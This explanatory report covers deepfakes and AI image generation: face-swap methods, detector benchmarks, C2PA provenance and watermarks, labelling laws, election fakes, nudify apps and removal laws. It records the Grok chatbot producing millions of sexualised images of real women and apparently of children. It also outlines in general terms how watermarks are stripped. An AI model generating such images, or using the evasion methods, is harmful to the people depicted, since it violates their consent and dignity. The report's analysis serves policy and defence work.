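A different method let amateurs imitate real people. In autumn 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted videos, most of them pornographic, with celebrities' faces swapped in, and face-swapping code was soon free to download. The code trains one network, the encoder, to reduce any face to a list of numbers that captures its expression, angle and lighting. It also trains two decoders, one for each person, to rebuild that person's face from such a list. If the code encodes a frame of person A and rebuilds it with B's decoder, it produces B's face with A's expression.

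In January 2018 another Reddit user released FakeApp, which let people use this method by clicking a few buttons, though they still needed hundreds of pictures and a good graphics card. That month is a reasonable date for when face swaps became available. University researchers had demonstrated Face2Face, a program that changed politicians' expressions in video clips, in March 2016. Counting from that demonstration, L (the time defenders had) was about 22 months.

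Free generators that worked from a written description followed on 22 August 2022, when the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that ran on a gaming graphics card. Like OpenAI's Voice Engine, it started from random noise and removed it step by step. It had learned to do this from captioned pictures, which let it follow a description. L is more than eight years if counted from the first GAN, but four months if counted from April 2022, when OpenAI showed comparable pictures from DALL·E 2. The shorter figure is more useful, because nobody could have forged a news photograph with the GANs of 2014.

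Stable Diffusion's early pictures often had mangled hands and meaningless lettering. OpenAI's March 2025 image generator and Google's Nano Banana, from August 2025, could write legible text and change one detail in a photograph of a real person while leaving the rest nearly unchanged. Both companies released these tools to the public on the day they announced them or soon after, so L was close to zero.

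Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, tested the two companies' newer models, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. They made fakes in three ways: from a description alone, from another model's description of a real picture, and by editing a real picture directly. The fakes include natural scenes, receipts, documents and screenshots of web pages. In one example, a model changed the key information in a picture, and a second AI model judged the result genuine. Fakes of this quality soon circulated as news. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites fact checks of a picture of aircraft landing at a burning Beirut airport and of another showing Jeffrey Epstein by a pool with prominent people.

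### What the platforms banned and what they label

On 7 February 2018, about a month after FakeApp appeared, Reddit closed the forum where people exchanged face-swapped videos and banned fake sexual images of people who had not agreed to them.

Rules on political and other fakes took two years longer. In January 2020 Facebook said it would remove videos manipulated with AI if an average viewer would probably believe that the person shown had said words they never said. The rule exempted satire and videos edited only to omit words. It would not have covered the best-known political fake of the previous year, a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, slowed down to make her sound drunk. Twitter's rule, in force from 5 March 2020, applied to deceptively altered photographs and videos whether or not they were made with AI. Twitter labelled most of them and removed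 those likely to cause serious harm. It first applied the label to a video of Joe Biden that had been selectively cut without AI.

Twitter's choice to ignore the method made its rule more durable, since it already covered still pictures when Stable Diffusion arrived. Facebook's rule did not. In February 2024 the Oversight Board, a panel that reviews decisions by Facebook's owner, Meta, called the rule incoherent because it covered invented speech but not invented actions. Meta began labelling AI pictures, video and sound in May 2024 and largely stopped removing videos just for being manipulated. Photographers soon complained that "Made with AI" was appearing on real photographs they had only retouched, so in July Meta changed the wording to "AI info". The panel behind that label says whether AI created a picture or only modified it, according to DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?*

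Platforms have mostly continued to remove less and label more. YouTube has required users to disclose realistic AI content since March 2024. In 2026 it began labelling some undisclosed photorealistic content itself, and Google added a panel to advertisements that explains how the advertiser made them (Satish M's *AI Labels Everywhere*, 2026). On 10 July 2026, TikTok announced better detection and a guide to recognising AI content, and it also joined the steering committee of the main labelling standard (The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026).

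Rules that depend on people declaring their own use of AI seem to work badly. Resemble AI, which sells AI detectors, ran its own detector over Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands and flagged 3,379 files, or one in eleven. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the other 3,377 carried no disclosure. Some of the flags are probably wrong. If the detector flagged 3% of genuine files by mistake, nearly a third of the 3,379 would be genuine, which would still leave more than two thousand undisclosed AI files. Some of these may now be illegal, because the EU, India, China and New York all require labels on certain advertisements (Rijo, *AI disclosure label*, 2026).

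### Detectors and the pictures they have not seen before

The US defence research agency DARPA started a programme called Media Forensics in 2016, more than a year before face-swapping code appeared on Reddit. It paid for software designed to detect physical traces of tampering, such as inconsistent lighting or camera noise. In 2019 DARPA announced a successor, Semantic Forensics, to detect details that did not make sense, such as mismatched earrings on a face. DARPA used the time before the public had forgery tools well, but its research could protect people only once someone installed the detectors, which also had a weakness that extra time did not fix.

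Facebook and several partners exposed that weakness with the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ran from December 2019 to March 2020. Competitors trained detectors on a large collection of face-swapped videos and followed their rankings on a public test set, whose actors did not appear in the training videos. The final ranking used 10,000 unseen videos. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) explains that these included new people and videos from outside the project, some of them deepfakes. Facebook reported that the best detector on the public test was right 82.56% of the time, and the best on the hidden test 65.18%. Guessing would have scored about 50%. A year later, *DFGC 2021* found that detectors' results in its own contest did little to predict their results on other collections.

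Detectors fail in this way because they learn the traces of particular generators. In an extreme case from *SciFigDetect* (2026), a detector called PatchFor correctly identified 98% of real scientific figures and 95% of figures made with OpenAI's generator, but only 12% of figures made with Nano Banana. Newer generators also leave fainter traces, and Zhang and colleagues note that the evidence in a forged receipt lies in letter strokes and table lines rather than in skin or foliage, which most detectors examine. They built a detector with one branch for texture and another for structure, and report that it is more stable on the new models.

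A detector can also get a misleadingly high laboratory score by measuring compression, if all the fakes in a collection are compressed differently from the real pictures. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) tests for such shortcuts by giving the task to a very simple classifier attached to a network not trained to find fakes. Any task that this classifier solves can be solved without forensic skill.

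Tests on fakes that people really shared give a more useful picture. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected deepfakes that circulated in 2024. It reports results partly as AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item:

AUC = P(score of a fake > score of a real item)

A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. According to the summary in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC on these deepfakes, so many were little better than guessing. No commercial detector reached 90% accuracy. On still images, the best commercial product scored 82%, while three open-source models scored 61 to 69%, even after extra training on similar material. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*,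 then raised one of those models to 81% just by tuning it better. Commercial tools did better on political deepfakes in *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), where the best, Reality Defender, classified 93.5% of images correctly.

The most recent large test, *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It tried 24 detectors of three kinds on 600 AI-made or AI-edited pictures, most of which had circulated as photographs, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. It collected the pictures by following news sites, fact-checkers and social media posts. Human reviewers confirmed each fake from evidence outside the picture, such as its creator's admission or the original photograph. Balanced accuracy, in the last column, is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine photographs accepted.

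| Detector | Fakes caught | Genuine photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors (average of 10) | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Language models trained for image forensics (average of 6) | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| General-purpose models (average of 8) | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best single model | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |

The visual detector with the best earlier record averaged 95% on eight older tests but only 60.6% on this one. Thirty-seven percent of the fakes fooled at least three quarters of the detectors. Small edits were especially hard to detect. In one Chinese case, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone.

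General-purpose models probably did better because they can use general knowledge about the world. For an image of the Hollywood sign burning, Kimi K3's answer cited the fact that the sign had survived that fire, along with odd letters and flames. These models also rely on context. When Yu and colleagues cropped away the surrounding post, with its captions and watermarks, the share of fakes that GPT-5.6-sol detected fell from 62% to 34%. The test may be harder than everyday use because fact-checkers tend to write about convincing fakes, but it leaves out every fake that nobody noticed.

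Even Gemini's low rate of false alarms would be a problem for a large platform. Suppose 1 in 100 uploaded photographs is fake. Out of 10,000 uploads, Gemini would catch 60 of the 100 fakes and flag about 155 of the 9,900 genuine photographs, so nearly three quarters of its flags would be wrong. A platform could use such a detector to choose photographs for human review, but not to remove them automatically.

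### Signed metadata and invisible watermarks

Provenance data avoids the guessing by recording how a picture was made when someone makes it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in February 2021. Its first version appeared in January 2022, seven months before Stable Diffusion. It works as follows:

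1. The AI generator, or a camera that supports the standard, writes a short record of the tool, the date and whether AI made the picture.
2. It computes a hash, a number that changes if anyone alters the picture, and adds this to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret cryptographic key that belongs to the company and stores the result inside the file.
4. A website that receives the picture checks the signature and recomputes the hash. If both match, it can trust the record and show a label.

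Editing software can add another signed entry to preserve the file's history. The signature shows if someone has tampered with the record, but nothing can be inferred from a missing record, and records are easily lost. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) describes how taking a screenshot removes the record, and how converting the file, exporting it from an editing program or uploading it to another platform can also remove it.

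An invisible watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. Google's SynthID, introduced in August 2023, uses one neural network to make tiny changes to the pixels and another to detect the pattern, even after some cropping or compression. A determined person can still remove such a watermark, and OCPL lists several ways, including strong compression, small calculated changes to the pixels, and having another AI model redraw the picture. The original Stable Diffusion code also added an invisible watermark, but users could turn it off by deleting one line.

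Provenance data can also reveal too much. Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker installs editing software that supports C2PA and asks for her name and email address. She later sends journalists footage of corporate wrongdoing and wants to stay anonymous. If the software writes her details into the file, it may reveal her identity even though she never used AI. Software makers can avoid this because C2PA does not require a personal name in the record, but users have to trust them to do so.

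### How often the labels appear

In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI pictures and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five platforms had promised to label such content, but they correctly labelled 169 posts, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share, 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own AI generators.

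Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 pictures and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest now labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 pictures.

Most of the failures happened because image generators and platforms use different kinds of record. OpenAI and Google write a C2PA record, while Meta's generator uses an older photo-description field maintained by IPTC, the news industry's standards body. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) found that LinkedIn seems to read only C2PA and Instagram only the IPTC field. A picture from ChatGPT therefore gets a label on LinkedIn but not on Instagram, while a picture from Meta's generator gets one on Instagram but not on LinkedIn. Pinterest reads both but could not interpret the newer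 form of C2PA that Google uses. IPTC recommends that generators write both kinds of record, which would take little work. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, so it almost certainly knew about the standard.

These percentages are close to the best case, because Indicator used generators whose makers had promised to mark their output. A forger would remove the mark or use an open-weight model that doesn't add one.

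Since 2 August 2026, laws in California and the EU have required many AI companies to offer the public a tool that recognises their own output. Ten days later, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported that seven of 13 large companies did not seem to have one. Only one of the other six companies' tools recognised every test picture from its own company's generator. These pictures should be the easiest for a company to detect, because it chose the mark that its tool looks for.

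Labels may also do little when they do appear. In a Canadian study, The Dais' *Human or AI*, small labels had no meaningful effect on whether people trusted or shared AI content. Only a full-screen warning that users had to click away clearly reduced exposure, and no platform uses one. Platforms have a reason to prefer small labels, since full-screen warnings would annoy people looking at harmless AI images. Reserving the warnings for realistic images of public events would be a sensible compromise, though someone would have to decide which images qualify.

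### Labelling laws in China and the EU

China was the first to make labels compulsory. Reuters' *China announces new rules for online video and audio content* (November 2019) reported that anyone publishing video or audio made with AI would have to mark it prominently. The rule took effect on 1 January 2020 but did not define "prominent" or cover still pictures.

The Chinese government published a draft of broader rules on what it calls deep synthesis in January 2022, which Creemers (2022) translated as *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*. This was seven months before Stable Diffusion was released, so officials were using what Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer. They issued the final version on 25 November 2022, and it came into force on 10 January 2023. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*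 (AGORA, 2022) require AI services to mark everything they generate in a way that does not disturb the user, and to add a visible label where the content might mislead the public. Services must also check their users' identities.

China published a draft of more detailed rules in September 2024 and the final version on 14 March 2025 (Technology's Legal Edge's *China released new measures for labelling AI generated and synthetic content*, 2025). The rules have applied since 1 September 2025. Under AGORA's translation, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), a platform must check each file for hidden marks. It must tell users that the content is AI-generated if it finds a mark, that it may be AI-generated if there is no mark but the uploader declares AI, and that it is suspected of being AI-generated if the platform detects only traces of AI generation. Users must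 declare AI content, and nobody may remove the marks or sell tools for removing them.

The results after ten months were mixed, according to OCPL. ByteDance's Dreamina offers paying customers pictures without a visible watermark, which the rules allow if the company keeps logs and leaves the hidden mark in place. Shops on the online marketplace Taobao sell watermark removal, which the rules forbid. OCPL still found many unlabelled AI videos on WeChat and the social network Rednote in June 2026. Human artists complained that their work was wrongly labelled as AI, and some streamed themselves drawing to prove the work was theirs.

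The authorities enforce the rules, though not very harshly. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reported that they punished three platforms in April 2026 with measures such as warnings and orders to improve. Between January and mid-May, they removed more than 520,000 short videos in a campaign over labels and misleading content (Yicai Global, 2026). OCPL puts daily video uploads in China at more than 130 million, so these removals amount to about 0.4% of one day's uploads. The rules don't specify how much unlabelled content a platform has to catch.

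The EU was much slower. The European Commission proposed a duty to disclose deepfakes in April 2021 as part of the AI Act. The act became law on 1 August 2024, and its Article 50, which covers labelling, has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generators must put a machine-readable mark on the output. Organisations that use them must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it. People who share a fake in a purely private capacity don't have to label it. The duty is therefore narrower than EBU Spotlight reported when it wrote that all AI-generated content in the EU now needs a label. According to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026), companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

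A late amendment then postponed part of Article 50. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the article was due to apply (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Generators already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). The delay covered nearly every generator people were using. It has only just ended (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026), so there is no evidence yet of how many companies comply.

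The table gives the response delay R in calendar months, counted from cheap face-swapping and from free image generators.

| Defence | In force | R from face swaps (January 2018) | R from free generators (August 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit's ban on fake sexual images | February 2018 | +1 | −54 |
| China's rule on video and audio | January 2020 | +24 | does not cover still pictures |
| Facebook's rule on AI video | January 2020 | +24 | does not cover still pictures |
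| Twitter's rule on altered media | March 2020 | +26 | −29 |
| China's deep synthesis rules | January 2023 | +60 | +5 |
| Meta's AI labels | May 2024 | +76 | +21 |
| China's detailed labelling rules | September 2025 | +92 | +37 |
| Article 50, new generators | August 2026 | +103 | +48 |
| Article 50, existing generators | December 2026 | +107 | +52 |

China's rules each took about a year to go from draft to taking effect, while the EU's took more than five years. The EU was slower partly because it put labelling into a very large general AI law, and its parliament and 27 governments had to agree on the text. Chinese regulators can issue such rules themselves. But China's faster system has not clearly produced better labelling, because platforms in both places depend on the same fragile marks and unreliable detectors.

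### Election deepfakes

In 2024, countries with about half the world's population held national elections. Later counts suggest that deepfakes did not mislead voters on the large scale many people had expected. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University reviewed 78 election deepfakes that the magazine *Wired* had collected. About half were not meant to deceive, and for most of the others, people could have made similarly misleading content cheaply without AI. Meta said that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections.

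Meta had an interest in reporting a low number and could count only the fakes that someone recognised. Neither count measures how many votes a fake changed, which is extremely hard to establish. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake audio recording appeared in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party came second. The recording may have caused the defeat, but nobody has shown that it did.

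Twenty technology companies signed an agreement on election deepfakes in February 2024. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the US candidates in the month before election day. The fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire led to an investigation within days and a large fine, which may have discouraged other consultants from doing the same.

These measures probably do not explain most of the low harm. Stable Diffusion had been free for two years, and from August 2024 the chatbot Grok made pictures of the candidates with few restrictions. Even in October 2025, after more practice, most platforms missed most AI content. A federal judge blocked most of a new California law against deceptive election deepfakes 15 days after the governor signed it. If convincing fakes had been very effective, people would have spread many of them despite these measures.

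A more likely explanation is that political deception never depended much on forging pictures. Yu and colleagues point out that a real photograph with the wrong date can support a false story as well as a forged one, and using one takes no technical skill. People also tend to accept claims that suit their side, so a fake often reaches an audience that already agrees with it. Labels on AI pictures don't address either problem. Kovalchuk (2026) similarly concludes in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that Article 50 can improve transparency but cannot by itself deal with foreign interference or political division.

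The 2024 elections are only weak evidence about later ones, because image generators then still often got text and hands wrong, and editing a real photograph convincingly took more effort than it does now. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* mentions AI-generated political advertisements in the campaign for the November 2026 US midterms, but it is too early for good studies of their effect.

Convincing fakes also make it easier to dismiss real pictures. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a crowd waiting for Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-generated. Thousands of people had been there, and news agencies had their own pictures, so the claim was easy to disprove. A photograph with a single witness would be much harder to defend. Detectors are too unreliable to settle such disputes, and the lack of an AI label doesn't prove that a picture is real. A signed record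 from the photographer's camera would help, but most cameras and phones in use still don't make one.

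## Fake sexual images, criminal law and removal duties

Fake sexual images of real people were the first widespread use of face-swapping code and are still one of its most common uses. In 2019 the research company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, of which 96 percent were pornographic. All the people in the videos on the specialist pornography sites it examined were women. Reddit banned such images in February 2018, but most governments took at least six years to pass comparable laws.

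### How undressing apps became cheap

In June 2019 an anonymous programmer began selling DeepNude, a $50 program that turned one photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the program worked only on women because its training pictures showed only women. The programmer withdrew it within days, after journalists wrote about it, but copies kept circulating. By mid-2020 a bot on the messaging app Telegram was making the same kind of fake nudes for free, or without a watermark for about $1.50. Sensity, formerly Deeptrace, found that people had publicly shared the bot's pictures of more than 100,000 women.

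Newer apps mostly use general image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The software treats the clothed part of the photograph as missing and fills it in to match the person's pose and skin. Other people often can't tell that the body is invented. Users can also adapt an open-weight model to one person by training a small add-on, rather than the whole model, on a handful of photographs. ISD cites researchers who found nearly 35,000 such add-ons for real people's likenesses.

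June 2019 is a reasonable availability date. That makes L, the time defenders had, zero, because the first public demonstration was a product already on sale. Face swaps had given some warning 18 months earlier. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* puts the turning point in 2023, when general-purpose models let anyone target any woman with a single photograph. That year, girls in at least nine countries discovered that male classmates had made fake sexual images of them. By 2026 the apps typically gave users one to five free images, then charged $1 or less each.

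### How common the images are

The research firm Graphika found that 34 undressing services had 24 million visitors in one month of 2023. ISD found 181 such websites in March 2026, with 40.1 million visitors a month. Average visitors per site fell from about 700,000 to 220,000, so the total grew because more sites were counted. Some of the increase may come from ISD's broader search, which included face-swapping and general editing sites without safeguards.

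Traffic to the largest sites is also hard to compare over time. Indicator counted more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. ISD's top ten averaged about 54 million a month that winter. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports more than 38 million for the leading sites in October 2026. Each list contains different websites, so the figures show that the audience is large but not how fast it is growing.

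Surveys measure victims more directly. Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers* cites one by the child-safety group Thorn, in which 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had been targeted with a deepfake nude. The UN children's agency, UNICEF, estimates that this has happened to as many as 1.2 million children in 11 countries, including 4% of children in some of them. In a 2025 Save the Children survey in Spain, 20% of young adults said it had happened to them as minors. Differences in wording and in how the surveys found participants could explain much of the gap between 4% and 20%. Surveys also miss teenagers who never learn that someone made a fake of them.

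### When the laws took effect

Virginia extended its "revenge porn" law to fake sexual images in July 2019, and California gave victims the right to sue from January 2020. In June 2020, South Korea made creating or sharing such images punishable by up to five years in prison, but prosecutors had to prove that the maker intended to distribute them.

In August 2024 Korean journalists exposed Telegram groups in which students shared fake sexual images of classmates and teachers. Parliament voted within about a month to drop the requirement of intent and to punish people who buy, keep or watch such images. Police recorded about 1,200 cases in 2024, up from 180 the year before, and most suspects were teenagers. The publicity probably led many more victims to come forward, so the increase is weak evidence about whether the new law deters anyone.

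Sharing a fake sexual image became a specific crime in England and Wales in January 2024. In June 2025 Parliament approved a further offence of creating one, but the government did not bring it into force until February 2026, after the Grok scandal.

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act became law on 19 May 2025. IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains that its ban on knowingly publishing such images, real or fake, took effect immediately, and that almost every state already had criminal laws on deepfakes. Platforms got a year to prepare for their duty to remove images.

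The table gives the response delay R in calendar months, counted from cheap face swaps and from the first undressing app.

| Law | In force | R from face swaps (January 2018) | R from DeepNude (June 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, sharing | July 2019 | +18 | +1 |
| California, right to sue | January 2020 | +24 | +7 |
| South Korea, making and sharing | June 2020 | +29 | +12 |
| England and Wales, sharing | January 2024 | +72 | +55 |
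| South Korea, keeping and watching | October 2024 | +81 | +64 |
| US, publishing | May 2025 | +88 | +71 |
| England and Wales, creating | February 2026 | +97 | +80 |
| US, removal by platforms | May 2026 | +100 | +83 |
| EU, ban on the tools | December 2026 | +107 | +90 |

Counted from the start of 2023, as Indicator's account would suggest, the first three laws were early and the US removal duty was 40 months late. Lawmakers who waited until schoolchildren became victims had already seen five years of fakes of actresses and other prominent women.

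### How the 48-hour removal duty works

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers websites and apps that carry material from their users, but not email or internet access providers. A removal goes as follows:

1. The victim, or someone acting for her, sends the platform a signed request. It has to identify the image, give contact details and state in good faith that she did not consent to its publication.
2. The platform has 48 hours from receiving a valid request to remove the image. It must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies that it knows of.
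3. If the platform fails to do so, she can report it to the FTC, which can seek up to $53,088 per violation.

If a student reports a fake sexual image at 8 p.m. on Friday, the platform has until 8 p.m. on Sunday to remove it. A cropped version that a classmate posts on Saturday may not count as identical, so the student may have to send another request. She also has to contact every other platform where the image appears.

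In the days before the removal duty began, the FTC reminded 15 large companies of it, including Meta, TikTok and X. On 20 May 2026, the FTC warned 12 undressing services that they seemed to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal. The letters are not formal findings, according to the FTC's template. The act does little about the tools themselves, since a service could apparently fix the problem stated in the letters by adding a request form and keep selling fake nudes.

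In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directed victims to a complaints website. The commission does not seem to have announced any fine or lawsuit under the removal duty by early December. The act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how quickly they respond, so nobody outside the companies can tell how well the act works.

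### Image-matching databases and search results

Victims can also ask several companies at once to block an image. StopNCII, run by a British charity since 2021, serves adults. A US service, also called Take It Down, has done the same for people under 18 since 2023. The victim selects the picture on her phone or computer, which calculates its hash and sends only the hash to the service's database. Participating platforms compare it with the hashes of pictures their users upload.

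Unlike the hashes in signed provenance records, these have to stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. One common method, PDQ, summarises the broad pattern of light and dark in 256 ones and zeros. The difference between two pictures is

d = the number of positions at which their hashes differ

A typical rule accepts a match if two hashes differ at 31 or fewer positions. The hashes of two unrelated pictures would differ at about 128 positions on average, so false matches are rare. Heavy cropping can still defeat the comparison. A bigger problem is that anyone can make a second fake from the same holiday photograph, and its hash will not match the first. The method also works only if the victim has a copy of the image and the platform takes part.

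Microsoft reported that it had acted on 268,899 images in Bing by August 2024 in a trial using StopNCII's database. Google said in July 2024 that changes to its ranking had cut exposure to explicit images by more than 70% in searches for this kind of content. Both figures come from the companies and measure how often people encounter the images, not how many people make them. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom (2026) warned companies on 9 September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

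Search engines have done less about the tools. ISD found links to undressing apps on the first page of results at Google, Bing and Yahoo, sometimes through articles on unrelated websites. A quarter of visits to the top ten undressing sites came from unpaid search results. ISD also asked six chatbots, including Grok, for a list of such apps, and all six refused.

### App stores, advertisements and payments

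In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's App Store that could digitally undress women. People had downloaded them 705 million times, though many of the apps also had innocent uses. Both stores removed most of them. ISD still found such apps in March by searching for obvious terms, but found none in June, so the stores had evidently responded by then. Those searches would miss general photo editors that can do the same thing.

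There has been less progress on advertising. Meta promised in June 2025 to crack down on advertisements for undressing tools, yet Indicator found more than 25,000 of them on Meta's platforms that year. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* found at least 4,431 more that had appeared since 4 December. Some of the advertisements led to services that didn't deliver the promised pictures.

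Pressure from payment and hosting companies has clearly worked in a few cases. In May 2025 Civitai, a marketplace for image-model add-ons, banned add-ons depicting real people after payment companies objected. MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for sharing fake pornography, closed that month after losing a service provider.

But undressing sites have found ways around card companies. ISD followed the payments at 28 sites and found that on some, what looked like an ordinary card checkout actually bought cryptocurrency. At least four accepted Telegram's in-app currency, which users can buy through Apple or Google. One site with more than a million visits a month advertised for "dealers" to accept money through their personal payment accounts, promising $1,000 to $5,000 a month. None of these companies can stop people from running free models on their own computers, which one group on the forum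 4chan teaches others to do.

### Lawsuits against app makers

San Francisco sued the operators of 16 undressing websites in August 2024. *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that after 18 months the city had served eight defendants and settled with two, and that 11 websites had shut down, at least in California. City attorney David Chiu said victims could rarely sue for themselves because they could not find out which website had made the image.

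Ofcom also fined one of the defendants, Itai Tech, £50,000 in November 2025 for failing to check its visitors' ages. The following April, ISD could reach 163 of its 181 sites from Britain, and only two of those checked visitors' ages. The traffic counts show no sign that lawsuits have reduced demand. Graphika's *(Don't) Look at This Photograph* describes the services as adaptable despite regulation and moderation.

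### The Grok case

At the end of December 2025, the use of AI to undress people in photographs spread from obscure websites to X, a major social network. Users began replying to women's photographs and asking Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into X, to put the women in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly under the original pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

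About 23,000 of those appeared to show children. This number is extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 pictures, and some of the images may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse images. It is therefore not a minimum count of such images, although Vergnolle (2026) treats it as one in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Even a much lower number would be extraordinary for a mainstream product.

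Ofcom wrote to X on 5 January 2026 and gave it four days to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. The European Commission ordered X that week to preserve its records on Grok. On 9 January X limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers, but similar functions remained available elsewhere, including on Grok's own website, according to Creatives Unite's *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore*. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general opened another on 14 January, the same day X introduced broader restrictions on using Grok to undress real people in images.

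The restrictions seem to have mostly worked. ISD counted more than 428,000 posts from November to the end of March that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most came before 12 January. Users still made 33,000 of these requests in February and 15,000 in March, but Grok appeared to have stopped complying. However, pictures from December were still on X in late March.

The regulators' influence is hard to separate from that of bad publicity and the two national blocks. Ofcom and the Commission could start immediately because laws already in force covered X. But at the estimated rate, Grok produced more than a million pictures between Ofcom's letter and X's first restriction.

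Final decisions have taken much longer. heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reports that the Commission opened its formal case on 26 January but saw no need for emergency measures because X was trying to fix its filters. The Commission had still not decided by 3 December. Vergnolle argues that X should have examined the danger beforehand because EU law requires the largest platforms to assess their risks every year. None of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item".

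A gap in the law limited Britain's case. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the web or produces pornography. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, which left only X to investigate. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, and it had issued no provisional finding by then, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). X could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

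The case did speed up new laws. Members of the European Parliament proposed a ban on undressing systems in March 2026, negotiators agreed on it on 7 May, and it took effect on 2 December. By comparison, the EU's labelling rules for deepfakes had taken more than five years. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

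Mantzarlis found that nine of the ten most-visited undressing websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy that morning. Because this was the first day, the count measures how many services had withdrawn voluntarily, not whether enforcement will work.

### Free speech and wrongful removals

Before the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil-liberties groups opposed its removal duty. They argued that 48 hours was too short to check a request, so platforms would delete whatever people complained about. US copyright law lets uploaders contest a removal and makes people who knowingly file false claims liable for damages, but the act does neither. Donald Trump added to these worries in March 2025 by telling Congress that he would use the law himself too. Critics also fear that platforms will scan private messages to protect themselves.

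The financial incentives support the objection about wrongful removals. A platform that deletes a lawful picture in good faith is immune from liability, whereas keeping an unlawful one risks a large penalty. If p is the chance that a request is justified and q the chance that the FTC would pursue a refusal, the expected penalty for refusing is

p × q × $53,088

With q at one in a thousand, this is about $53 × p. If a post earns the platform five cents, removing it is cheaper than leaving it up whenever p is above roughly 0.1%. Paying someone to look at the picture would cost more than the post earns. Reputation and users' complaints may make platforms more careful than this calculation suggests, but the act gives them little reason to take that care.

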